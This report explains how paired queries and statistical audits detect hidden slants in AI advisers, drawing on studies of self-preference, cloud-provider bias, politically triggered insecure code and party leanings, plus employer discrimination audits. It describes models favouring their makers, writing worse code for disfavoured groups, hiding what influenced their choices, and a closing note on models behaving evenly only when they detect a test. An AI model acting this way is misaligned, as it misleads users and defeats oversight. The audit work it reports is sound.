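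Even a rise of 2 points would take fairly few trials to detect on these flights, because an impartial adviser has almost no reason to choose the expensive one, so each exception stands out. Exceptions would not stand out if the slant were confined to choices between closely matched options.

In the book experiment, hiding the chatbot's intent roughly halved the sponsors' gain over chance, from 41 points to 21, and roughly quadrupled the number of choices needed to detect it, from 9 to 34. Only the search ranking had an effect near 2 points, and the experiment could not distinguish it from zero. With about 400 people in that group, the chance of detecting a true effect of 2.4 points was less than one in four.

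An auditor's wording can sharply raise the number of pairs needed. In *Just Ask for a Table*, which repeated the flight experiments, the most effective user prompt cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open models. A reduction of that size would lower a rate of 50 per cent to about 1 per cent and raise the number of pairs needed from 16 to about 740.

Most of these slants are at least six times as large as the 1 or 2 points that a careful party would choose, so the experiments cannot show how well an audit detects a small one. Researchers could create a small slant of known size without training a new model. They could add an instruction to choose Arden between equal offers to a random 4 per cent of an adviser's queries. If the adviser always followed the instruction, Arden would get 52 per cent of the picks. The auditors would not know which advisers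 had received the instruction. About 400 audits with the slant and 400 without it would establish the detection rate to within about 4 points and the false alarm rate to within about 2. At 4,900 answers per audit, the experiment would need about 3.9 million answers.

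## Paired audits of AI systems in use

Auditors have tested many models in everyday use for slants toward beneficiaries including the model's own developer, cloud providers, governments and political parties. These auditors had no known answer to check their results against, unlike the researchers who planted a preference for owls. Most of the audit samples were also too small to detect a slant of 2 points.

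### Models that favour their own developer

A developer is an obvious candidate for the hidden beneficiary because it trains the model and writes its hidden instructions. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, researchers gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 a list of positive and negative words and asked them to write either their own name or a rival model's after each, in 80 conversations per comparison on the public websites. On average, each model put its own name after positive words and the rival's after negative ones for 87 to 98 per cent of the words.

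GPT-4o's preference vanished when the researchers repeated the test through the API. In 240 conversations per rival, it sided with itself 51 per cent of the time against Claude and 53 per cent against Gemini. On the website, the model apparently receives hidden instructions identifying it as ChatGPT. When the researchers added a line to the API version identifying it as ChatGPT, its preference for itself over Gemini rose to 94 per cent. When the line identified it as Gemini instead, the figure fell to 0.2 per cent. Models also strongly favoured Ramp AI, an invented company, when told that they were its invented product Kingo, so fame cannot explain that preference.

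An auditor can investigate a slant toward a developer by giving the model a false identity. If the slant shifts to the company named as the model's maker, it is probably self-preference. If it stays with one company, the cause could be either fame or a planted loyalty. Gemini preferred Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to OpenAI's Sam Altman about 95 per cent of the time under both identities, probably because Pichai is well known.

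Self-preference also affected business advice. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rated job candidates who had praised a particular AI model, as well as security software and a hospital chatbot that ran on a particular model. In 20 of 24 comparisons, they rated the option that matched their assigned identity significantly higher. The difference was often less than a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, but the ratings varied so little that a randomly chosen rating of the matching option was higher than one of the rival option 65.6 per cent of the time, almost 16 points above the 50 per cent expected without a slant. In a repeat of half the experiments, an instruction to be neutral only lowered the figure to 64.9 per cent.

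In *LLMs Play Favorites*, Pinkowish ran more than 5,000 trials in which a model chose an AI supplier for a fictional company. The proposals from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Z.ai were identical except for the vendor's name. Both OpenAI models tested chose OpenAI unusually often, even when given no information about their own identity.

Pinkowish rotated the order of the proposals, which turned out to be essential:

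| Model | Chose first vendor | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.2% | 15.1% | 14.7% | 37.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31.9% | 24.8% | 20.5% | 22.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 35.3% | 15.9% | 21.6% | 27.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 28.1% | 12.2% | 19.5% | 40.2% |

An even-handed model would choose each vendor 25 per cent of the time. If Pinkowish had always listed the vendors alphabetically, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have appeared to favour Anthropic by 8 percentage points because Anthropic came first. GPT-5.4 mini could have favoured OpenAI by 5 points and still looked neutral because OpenAI came third.

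Real products differ in quality, so an audit of real recommendations needs another standard of comparison. *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations* (Dubash and Friedler, 2026) used performance benchmarks. On average, models ranked their own company's products 0.2 positions higher than the benchmarks justified, equivalent to moving up one place in one list out of five. If a product's rank typically varies by one position between answers, detecting a shift that small takes about 200 rankings.

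The software around a model can affect its choices more than the model itself does. Free Systems' *The Quiet Bundling* describes about 3,600 decisions by two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. When asked to write programs that call an AI model, Claude Code used Anthropic's software more than 80 per cent of the time and Codex used OpenAI's almost every time. The researchers then told Claude Code that OpenAI's software was better, using invented figures as support, and it still chose Anthropic's in 88 per cent of cases. The same model, Claude Opus 4.6, chose Anthropic's in only 16 per cent of cases through the API. An auditor who tested only the API would have missed the preference that programmers encounter in Claude Code.

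### Cloud providers in generated code

A programmer who asks an AI model for code that transcribes speech may get code that works only with one company's service. In *The Invisible Hand*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) gave 17,014 coding prompts to seven models from 2024 and analysed 591,083 answers. DeepSeek-V2.5 used Google's services in 98.6 per cent of its speech-recognition programs. For cloud hosting, the models used Amazon in more than 30 per cent of programs and Microsoft Azure in only 2 per cent, although Amazon had 32 per cent of the market and Microsoft had 23 per cent.

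When a prompt contained code, the models, without being asked, replaced the code's provider with another in 2 per cent of answers. The rate ranged from 1.4 to 3.9 per cent across models. In a separate test with human participants, 87 per cent failed to notice such a replacement.

Zhang and colleagues measured favouritism with the Gini index, which is high whenever a few providers receive most of the choices, whoever they are. A high index therefore can't show that a model favours its own provider. Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) measured that preference directly in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* and found almost no correlation between it and a model's Gini index.

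The audit used 20 programming tasks for which several providers offer comparable services, and collected 1,200 answers from each of 13 models. Ten of the models had links to one of the providers. The other three, from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, had no known links and served as reference models. The analysis kept repeated answers to the same prompt together and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.

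Six of the ten linked models chose their own provider significantly more often than the reference models did, by 2.6 to 18.8 points. Two chose it significantly less often. When the models worked as agents and wrote whole ten-file projects, all seven linked models tested favoured their own provider, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so by 39.2 points.

An agent's early choice also affected later ones. If Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google in the first file, it used Google for about 92 per cent of later, unrelated tasks in matched comparisons. The reference models stayed with their first provider 45 per cent of the time. A small slant in the first decision could therefore lead the agent to choose the beneficiary several more times. Because the choices within a project are linked, an auditor should count the whole project as one observation.

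The significance tests allow for chance variation in the answers but not for ordinary differences between models. Mistral's model chose Amazon in 15.5 per cent of answers, compared with an average of 30.8 per cent for the other two reference models. No known business link explains this 15-point gap, yet it is larger than the 12.2 points by which Amazon's own Nova Pro exceeded the reference average. Nova Pro's excess ranged from 5.6 to 22.4 points depending on which reference models the researchers used, and more queries would not narrow that range.

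The results for agents are more convincing because all five developers' models leaned toward their own provider. If each developer's models were equally likely to lean toward or away from their provider, this would happen about once in 32 times. Catal and colleagues say their results are not evidence of intent.

### Code for politically sensitive groups

A model can also serve a state by giving worse help to people the state dislikes. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a test for this in DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. The security company wrote 50 coding tasks and combined each with 121 descriptions of the customer, such as a financial institution in Taiwan or an organization run by Uyghurs. It ran every combination five times, producing 30,250 answers. The descriptions were irrelevant to the tasks, so any effect on the quality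 of the code would be a slant.

Serious security flaws appeared in 19 per cent of the programs requested with no description and 27.2 per cent of those requested for an industrial control system in Tibet. Each figure comes from about 250 answers. If the answers were independent, the difference of 8.2 points would have a P value of about 0.03. This is weak evidence because, with 120 descriptions to compare with the baseline, about six would pass a 5 per cent cut-off by chance. A Bonferroni correction would require a P value below 0.0004, and CrowdStrike describes no correction.

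A stronger test would pool all the descriptions that mention Tibet and compare them with the same descriptions without the mention. CrowdStrike does report significantly worse code when the descriptions mention Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, and these related results are harder to dismiss than one alone. DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45 per cent of requests for Falun Gong, while Western models almost never refused them.

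The AI judge that rated the code was 91 per cent accurate on 85 answers that a person had also rated. If its errors were equally common in both directions, they would shrink a true difference of 10 points to the 8.2 that CrowdStrike measured. But the judge could have reacted to words such as "Tibet" in the code, which would exaggerate the difference.

CrowdStrike doubts that anyone trained the model to write insecure code. The company suggests that training to follow Communist Party values may have given the model negative associations with these groups, and that these associations then affected unrelated work.

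### Political parties

Developers test their own models for political bias with a form of paired query. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair asked for the same kind of help from opposing sides, such as an essay for Democratic health policy and one for Republican health policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two answers were equally thorough and well supported. The scores were 97 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4.

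These scores don't show which party did better in the unbalanced pairs. A score of 95 per cent leaves about 68 such pairs, and all of them could favour the same party. If Anthropic published which party each pair favoured, anyone could apply McNemar's test, which would reliably detect a split of about two to one.

The choice of grader also affects what a paired audit can detect. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5, used as a grader, sometimes rated a pair of answers even-handed when one was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. A model that quietly gave one party less help could pass an audit that used this grader.

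In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI scores each answer separately, using about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, ranging from an emotionally charged liberal question to an emotionally charged conservative one. Charged liberal prompts drew more biased answers than charged conservative ones. With 100 topics, the test can reliably detect such an asymmetry only if one side draws the more biased answer on at least about 64 per cent of them.

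OpenAI also graded a sample of real ChatGPT answers and estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent showed signs of political bias. Most of those answers presumably had nothing to do with politics. If one in 100 was political, the estimate would allow for bias in up to 1 per cent of political answers. Grading each answer separately would also miss a slant like the purchasing adviser's.

Asking a model to choose a candidate can reveal a lean that balanced essays do not. In October 2026, the research studio Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in 479 US election races. It asked about each race three times and told the models to name one candidate without hedging. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) reports that, among the answers that named a major-party candidate, GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 1,082 of 1,111 and Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 952 of 1,038.

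Refusals cannot explain these results. GPT-6.1 Sol refused 313 times, but even if it would otherwise have chosen the Republican every time, Democrats would still have received 76 per cent of its choices. Grok refused 375 times, and even if it would otherwise have chosen the Democrat every time, Republicans would still have received 67 per cent. Convovo didn't swap party labels between candidates, so the test does not separate party from merit. But both models considered the same candidates and agreed in less than 10 per cent of races, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), so merit can't justify both sets of choices.

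The result depends heavily on how people use the models. The ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to answer the same question. When Convovo turned off web search and listed the candidates' names and parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races.

A much larger test in Sweden found no lean toward any party. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes about 148,000 texts that six models wrote on 107 political issues before the election. The researchers compared each text's position with the parties' positions. Most models were near the middle, though Grok deviated significantly on migration, crime and gender.

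### How users found Grok 4's slant

Users found the clearest slant toward one person without statistical tests. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, users could see its reasoning and web searches. Some asked which side it supported in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict and saw it search for posts by Elon Musk, who controlled xAI, before it answered. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced this with a single question. xAI later explained that the model had reasoned that it had no opinions of its own but, as xAI's product, should look for the views of the company or Musk. xAI then changed the model's instructions.

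Finding this slant by counting answers would have been slow. Nobody knows how often an even-handed model should side with Musk, so an auditor would have needed a reference model and many questions on which Musk's views were unusual. A search for Musk's posts is far stronger evidence than an answer that agrees with him, because a model with no connection to him would almost never make that search.

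Free Systems partly explained Claude Code's preference in the same way. In its reasoning, the agent dismissed the evidence for OpenAI's software and cited a built-in description of how to use Anthropic's. This method works only when a model's reasoning is visible and mentions the real influence. In the drug-advertising experiment, models that explained their choices mentioned the advertisement only about three times in ten.

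### Laboratory prompts and real conversations

Most of these audits used fresh conversations with no information about the user, but ChatGPT can remember what people have told it. Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes an audit with 160 American users just before the midterm elections. Each user asked the same political questions in their own account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Comparing the two answers without memory showed how much answers vary by chance. Two AI judges then rated every answer's partisan slant without being told whether memory was on.

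With memory on, answers moved toward the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations. At that size, a personalized answer would be more favourable to the party than an unpersonalized one about 53 times in 100. That is 3 points above an even split, close to the purchasing adviser's 2-point slant. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of its 576 answers when asked for voting advice, so the difference seems to come from what the answers emphasized.

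A laboratory audit would miss this slant because the audit includes no user history. An audit of real accounts could also miss it if the results were averaged across all users, because the shifts for Democrats and Republicans would tend to cancel out. The estimate is preliminary, and its P value is reported only as below 0.05.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test.

### What the null results rule out

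The table gives the smallest effect each audit could detect with 80 per cent power and a 5 per cent false alarm rate, without correction for multiple tests. Except where noted, it treats answers as independent, which makes some of these audits look more sensitive than they were.

| Audit | Sample for one comparison | Result (points) | Smallest detectable effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Extreme Self-Preference*, GPT-4o through the API | 240 conversations | 1 and 3 | 8 |
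| *Extreme Self-Preference*, business advice | 240 ratings of each option | 16 on average | 7 |
| Pinkowish, one vendor's share | At most about 1,250 trials | OpenAI favoured by its own models | 3.4 |
| Free Systems, grading code | 125 grades per supposed author | No clear preference | 10 |
| Zhang and colleagues, replaced providers | About 82,000 answers per model | Rates from 1.4% to 3.9% | 0.2 to 0.4, depending on repeats |
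| Catal and colleagues, GPT-5.4 | 1,200 answers, grouped by prompt | 0.5 | 4.7 |
| CrowdStrike, one description | 250 answers with it and 250 without | 8.2 | 11 |
| Anthropic, net difference between parties | 1,350 pairs | Direction not given | 1.7 |
| Convovo, one model's lean | 479 races | 47 and 42 | 6 |
| Chalmers, the 107 issues tested | About 24,700 texts per model | No party favoured | 0.9 |
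| Chalmers, political issues in general | 107 issues | No party favoured | Up to 13.5 |
| Algorithms+Elections Project | 160 users | 3 | 3 to 4 |

The two Chalmers rows differ because many texts on the same issue add little evidence about issues the researchers left out. The null result therefore makes a large party lean unlikely but doesn't rule out a lean of a few points.

A good score on a small test can be less reassuring than it looks. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from a machine-run news site, reports a test of two recent Claude models on 36 pairs of opposing political requests. The judge found 34 to 36 pairs balanced. A model that treated 5 per cent of pairs unevenly would still have about a one in six chance of a perfect score.

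A null result on one task may not apply to another. Free Systems found no sign that the coding agents graded code higher when it was supposedly written by their own company's model, yet the same agents strongly preferred their own company's products when writing programs. In the cloud-provider audit, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus showed no preference for Alibaba in single answers, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.4 to +0.6 points. That interval excludes a slant of 1 point, but the model favoured Alibaba by 3.3 points when it worked as an agent.

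A null result can also depend on how the auditor defines the beneficiary. When Catal and colleagues counted OpenAI and its partner Microsoft as one provider, GPT-5.4's preference for its own provider was 0.5 points, with an interval from −2.8 to +3.8. When they counted the two separately, OpenAI's services had an advantage of 3.6 points and Microsoft's Azure had a disadvantage of 3.2, and neither interval included zero.

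## What audits of employers show about finding a few biased actors

Economists faced the same statistical problem when they tested employers for discrimination. For a paper published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Equivalent applications received 50 per cent more callbacks under names such as Emily and Greg than under names such as Lakisha and Jamal, according to BFI's *A Discrimination Report Card* (2024). That average showed that discrimination existed, but not which employers were responsible. To find them, researchers have to test many employers with few observations on each, and most of the gaps in callbacks are small.

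These studies are the fullest field test of the methods in the earlier sections, and their parts match those of an AI audit closely:

| Audit of employers | Audit of an AI adviser |
|---|---|
| A job or firm that may discriminate | A candidate that may be the beneficiary |
| Matched applications with white and Black names | Paired queries with the suppliers' names swapped |
| Gap in callback rates | Slant |
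| Share of jobs that discriminate | Share of candidates the adviser favours |
| Industry | Faction |

### Judging one job by the others

Suppose a researcher sends an employer four applications for one job, two with white names and two with Black names, and the employer calls back only the two white applicants. An even-handed employer that calls back two of the four would pick both white applicants one time in six, so the P value is 0.17. No other result from four such applications would be stronger evidence of discrimination against Black applicants, so a test that looks at each job separately can never reach the usual 5 per cent cut-off.

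Kline and Walters (2021), in *Reasonable Doubt*, infer more by treating the study as many tiny experiments on jobs from the same population. This method, called empirical Bayes, uses the results from all the jobs to estimate how common discrimination is. That estimate serves as the prior probability, which Bayes's rule combines with the evidence from a particular job to show how suspicious its result is.

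An earlier version of the paper, *Audits as Evidence* (2019), works through an example with the Boston and Chicago data:

1. The researcher takes all the jobs that called back exactly two of the four applicants. In 34 per cent of them, both were white.
2. The researcher works out how many of these jobs could be even-handed. Even-handed jobs would call back only the two Black applicants one time in six. If only 10 per cent of the jobs did so, for example, at most 60 per cent could be even-handed. By using all the callback patterns together, Kline and Walters set the limit at 56 per cent.
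3. One sixth of those even-handed jobs would call back only the white applicants by chance. They make up at most 9.3 per cent of the group.
4. The researcher divides 9.3 by 34. At most about 27 per cent of the jobs that called back only the white applicants are even-handed, so about 73 per cent or more discriminate.

The share of jobs with this callback pattern that discriminate can vary between populations. In a later study of 2,305 job listings for recent graduates, it was at least 85 per cent.

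Kline and Walters prove that if an investigator uses these probabilities to accuse only jobs that are more than 80 per cent likely to discriminate, at most 20 per cent of the accusations will be false on average. This rule limits the same kind of error as the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The limit holds however rare discrimination is, provided the estimated probabilities are right.

### Ten applications per job

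To find out how many discriminating employers a regulator could catch, Kline and Walters fitted a model with two types of job to the graduate data. In the model, employers discriminate against Black applicants in 17 per cent of jobs and not at all in the rest. A separate calculation that doesn't rely on the model gives 17 per cent as a minimum. They then calculated what would happen if a regulator sent more applications and accused an employer only when the probability of discrimination was at least 80 per cent.

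With four applications per job, the regulator would flag almost none of the jobs where the employer discriminates. With ten, five from each group, it would flag about 7.5 per cent of those jobs and wrongly flag fewer than 0.2 per cent of the others. Out of 1,000 jobs, 170 would involve discrimination, and the regulator would flag about 13 of those and wrongly flag fewer than two others.

The detection rate is low partly because employers in the graduate study called back only one application in six, and a job with no callbacks provides no comparison. A looser rule would catch more cases of discrimination but make many more mistakes. With four applications per job, a rule that wrongly flags 1 per cent of jobs without discrimination would flag some jobs with only a 33 per cent probability of discrimination, and most of the jobs it flagged would be false positives.

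The detection rate rises to almost 10 per cent if the regulator gives the Black applicants the stronger résumés and the white applicants the weaker ones, because an employer that still prefers the white applicants is especially suspect. An AI auditor can similarly give the suspected beneficiary the worse offer. In both cases, the auditor first needs to know how much quality normally affects the decision.

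These figures are of little use for judging small slants, because the discrimination in the model is extreme. At a discriminating job, a white applicant's odds of a callback are more than 50 times a Black applicant's. For the adviser that picks Arden 52 times in 100, the corresponding odds ratio is 1.17. The estimate for employers is also very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval, calculated from its standard error, that runs from about 3 times to more than 1,000 times.

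The regulator's best rule also depends on how much a small amount of discrimination matters. Kline and Walters considered a cautious regulator who doesn't trust the two-type model and wants to limit the worst possible outcome. In the 2019 version, this regulator should make an accusation when a job's probability of discrimination is above 18 per cent, but in the later version the threshold is 83 per cent. The 2019 calculation treated every missed discriminator as equally bad, while the later one gave more weight to severe discrimination. An AI auditor must similarly decide whether missing a slant of half a point is as bad as missing one of 10 points.

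### When the prior is itself uncertain

Empirical Bayes can make a single result look more informative than it is. Kline and Walters also analysed a study of 799 jobs in Mexico City that each received applications from four men and four women. They estimated that at least 97 per cent of the jobs that called back four women and no men discriminated against men. For jobs that called back one woman and no men, their estimate was at least 74 per cent, down from 90 per cent in the 2019 version of their paper.

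Both estimates allow for the fact that many different populations of employers could produce the same callback rates. But they treat the rates measured on 799 jobs as exact. Gu, Ignatiadis and Shaikh (2025), in *Reasonable Uncertainty*, also allowed for sampling error. They considered every population that fitted the data reasonably well and took the lowest probability of discrimination that any of them implied:

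| Callbacks | Minimum probability of discrimination against men, original estimate | After allowing for sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| Four women, no men | 97% | 88% |
| One woman, no men | 74% | 2% |

Two other methods gave 89 and 92 per cent for the first pattern and 1 per cent for the second.

The difference comes from how much evidence each job provides. If an even-handed employer calls back four of the eight applicants, all four will be women only one time in 70. If it calls back just one, that person will be a woman half the time. The 74 per cent figure therefore depended almost entirely on the estimated population, and it fell sharply once that estimate became uncertain.

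Gu and colleagues also object to counting even a tiny difference in callback probabilities as discrimination. The objection matters more for AI advice, where ordinary favouritism produces a small slant for almost every possible beneficiary. They suggest asking what would happen if the same employer received four more applications from each sex. After callbacks to four women and no men, the odds that women would again receive more callbacks than men, rather than fewer, are at least 8.5 to 1. After a callback to one woman, those odds could be as low as 0.62 to 1, so the employer may well be even-handed. An auditor of an AI adviser can run the follow-up test instead of estimating its result.

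They accept that a regulator can use empirical Bayes to choose which employers to audit, since the method leads to good decisions on average. To penalize a particular firm, they suggest, a regulator may prefer a test that limits the error for that firm without relying on data about others. An AI auditor has the same reason for caution before accusing a named beneficiary.

### The 108-firm experiment

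Researchers can send only a few applications to a single job before it closes, but they can apply to many jobs at a large company. Kline, Rose and Walters (2024), in *A Discrimination Report Card*, describe an experiment that tested 108 of the largest American companies this way. Between October 2019 and April 2021, they sent about 84,000 applications to 11,000 entry-level jobs. They aimed to cover 125 jobs per company and send four pairs of applications to each job, with one white and one Black name in each pair.

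Each job at a company was in a different county, so one manager was less likely to handle several of them. For a similar reason, an AI auditor writes new scenarios instead of repeating old ones.

Applicants with Black names received 7 per cent fewer contacts from employers. Kline and colleagues estimate that the most discriminatory fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts lost to discrimination.

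Identifying those companies was much harder than estimating their share. For the 97 companies with enough data, the average white advantage was about 10 per cent, or 0.095 on a logarithmic scale, but the typical standard error was 0.104. Twenty-one companies appeared to favour Black applicants, but a joint test suggests this was due to chance. The white advantage at a typical company would have to be at least about a third to be detected with the usual 80 per cent power. Detecting the average gap at a single company would take about nine times as many applications.

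### Grades instead of accusations

Kline and colleagues therefore graded the companies instead of testing each one for discrimination. They used the results from all 97 to estimate how discrimination varies among them, then combined that estimate with each company's own results to calculate, for every pair of companies, the probability that one discriminates more than the other.

A strict ranking of all 97 companies would contain many mistakes. The researchers counted a wrongly ordered pair as four times as bad as a correctly ordered pair was good, so they had reason to rank one company above another only if that order was at least 80 per cent certain. Otherwise the two should share a grade. A computer search found the grades that best followed this rule while keeping all the comparisons consistent.

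The first version of the report card used only the companies' own results and the overall distribution. The second also used their industries, which explain more than half of the variation in discrimination across companies. BFI reports that the gaps were largest among car dealers, car-parts retailers and some other retailers.

| | Without industry | With industry |
|---|---|---|
| Grades | 3 | 4 |
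| Variation between companies that the grades explain | 25% | 70% |
| Companies with the worst grade | 2 | 9 |
| Average white advantage in the worst grade | 24% | 23% |
| All pairs placed in the wrong order | 3.9% | 5.6% |
| Pairs given different grades | 29% | 57% |
| Wrong order among pairs given different grades | 14% | 10% |

The last two rows follow from the published error rates and rank correlations. The overall error rate of about 5 per cent is low partly because of ties, since two companies with the same grade cannot be in the wrong order. The industry data helped the second report card rank twice as many pairs as the first, with fewer mistakes among those it ranks.

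The method estimates a typical level of discrimination for each industry and moves each company's estimate toward it. Someone auditing an AI adviser could do the same with suppliers that belong to one faction. If the adviser clearly favours most of a state's suppliers, a small measured slant toward another supplier from that state is more likely to be real. This is more flexible than pooling the suppliers into one test, because each supplier keeps its own estimate.

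It also means that a company's grade depends partly on how its competitors behave. Such a grade may be a reasonable way to choose whom to investigate, but it is a poor basis for an accusation. Kline and colleagues caution that their estimates do not establish that any company broke the law.

### Slants hidden in an average

The gender results show that an average can hide a few biased actors. Across the whole experiment, the difference in contact rates between men and women was no larger than chance could explain. Yet in the report card, four companies showed a strong preference for men and four for women. At these eight companies, the favoured sex received roughly 40 per cent more contacts on average. The other 89 showed little preference. In the same way, an auditor who tests only whether an adviser favours foreign suppliers on average could miss a strong slant toward a few of them.

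Grading can also help reveal a hidden group. In the 2023 version of the paper, Kline and colleagues graded the 76 first names they used by how often employers responded, without using data on which names were white or Black. Each name had appeared on about 1,100 applications. Contact rates clustered around 22.6 and 24.4 per cent, a difference of less than 2 percentage points.

The method sorted the names into two grades. Of the 23 names in the lower grade, 20 were Black. The higher grade contained 35 of the 38 white names but also 18 of the 38 Black ones. An AI auditor could use this method to look for a faction whose members are unknown, and the lower grade shows that the method can work with a gap of about 2 points. But the names were split evenly between the two groups, and a faction that made up 1 per cent of suppliers would be much harder to find.

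### Where the comparison breaks down

Queries to an AI adviser are cheap and easy to repeat, so an auditor depends less on what other candidates' results suggest. In the earlier bell-curve model of ordinary favouritism, with standard deviation τ, the empirical Bayes estimate of a candidate's slant is

measured slant × τ²/(τ² + s²)

where s is the standard error of the measurement. With τ at 3 points, a candidate with a measured slant of 10 points would have these estimates:

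| Answers about the candidate | Standard error (points) | Estimated slant (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 7.8 |
| 4,900 | 0.7 | 9.5 |

The other candidates' results determine most of the estimate after 100 answers but hardly matter after 4,900. Employer audits cannot collect that much evidence about one job. *Reasonable Doubt* assumes that an employer judges each application independently, and tests on studies with up to eight applications per job found no clear evidence against this. But Kline and Walters expect the assumption to fail if one job receives hundreds of applications.

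If 17 per cent of jobs discriminate, a study of 2,000 jobs includes about 340 examples from which to estimate the prior probability of discrimination. An AI adviser with a hidden beneficiary probably provides only one example of a planted slant, so the auditor has to assume the prior probability. The auditor can still use the other candidates to estimate how much ordinary favouritism varies, but the formula above treats the beneficiary as one of them, so it can shrink the estimate of a planted slant too much.

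Suppose one adviser in 100 has a planted slant and any of 2,000 candidates is equally likely to be the beneficiary. The prior probability for each candidate is one in 200,000. To reach an 80 per cent probability for one candidate, the auditor needs results 800,000 times more likely with a slant toward that candidate than without one. If 17 per cent of jobs in a population discriminate, a factor of about 20 is enough to reach the same probability for one job.

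Because queries cost little, an auditor can collect enough answers to make up for much of this difference. With a slant of 2 points, reaching a factor of 20 takes about 3,700 answers on average, and reaching 800,000 takes about 17,000. The much lower prior probability raises the number of answers needed less than fivefold. This calculation addresses only whether chance could explain an apparent slant, not whether someone planted a real one.

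The results for different candidates are also less independent than those for different employers. Each company in the 108-firm experiment made its own decisions, but all the choices in an AI audit come from a single adviser, so a change to its model can affect the results for every candidate at once.

Finally, the employers did not know that anyone was comparing their decisions. Each application had its own contact details and appeared to come from a different person. In the Mexico City data, callbacks showed no clear pattern by order of arrival, though one might have appeared if employers had noticed the experiment partway through. An AI provider, by contrast, can see thousands of similar purchasing questions arriving from one account, and a model may detect an artificial scenario even in a fresh conversation. Someone who plants a slant can also train the model to be even-handed whenever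 a question looks like a test. An auditor can make the test harder to detect by copying the wording of real customers and spreading the queries across many accounts.
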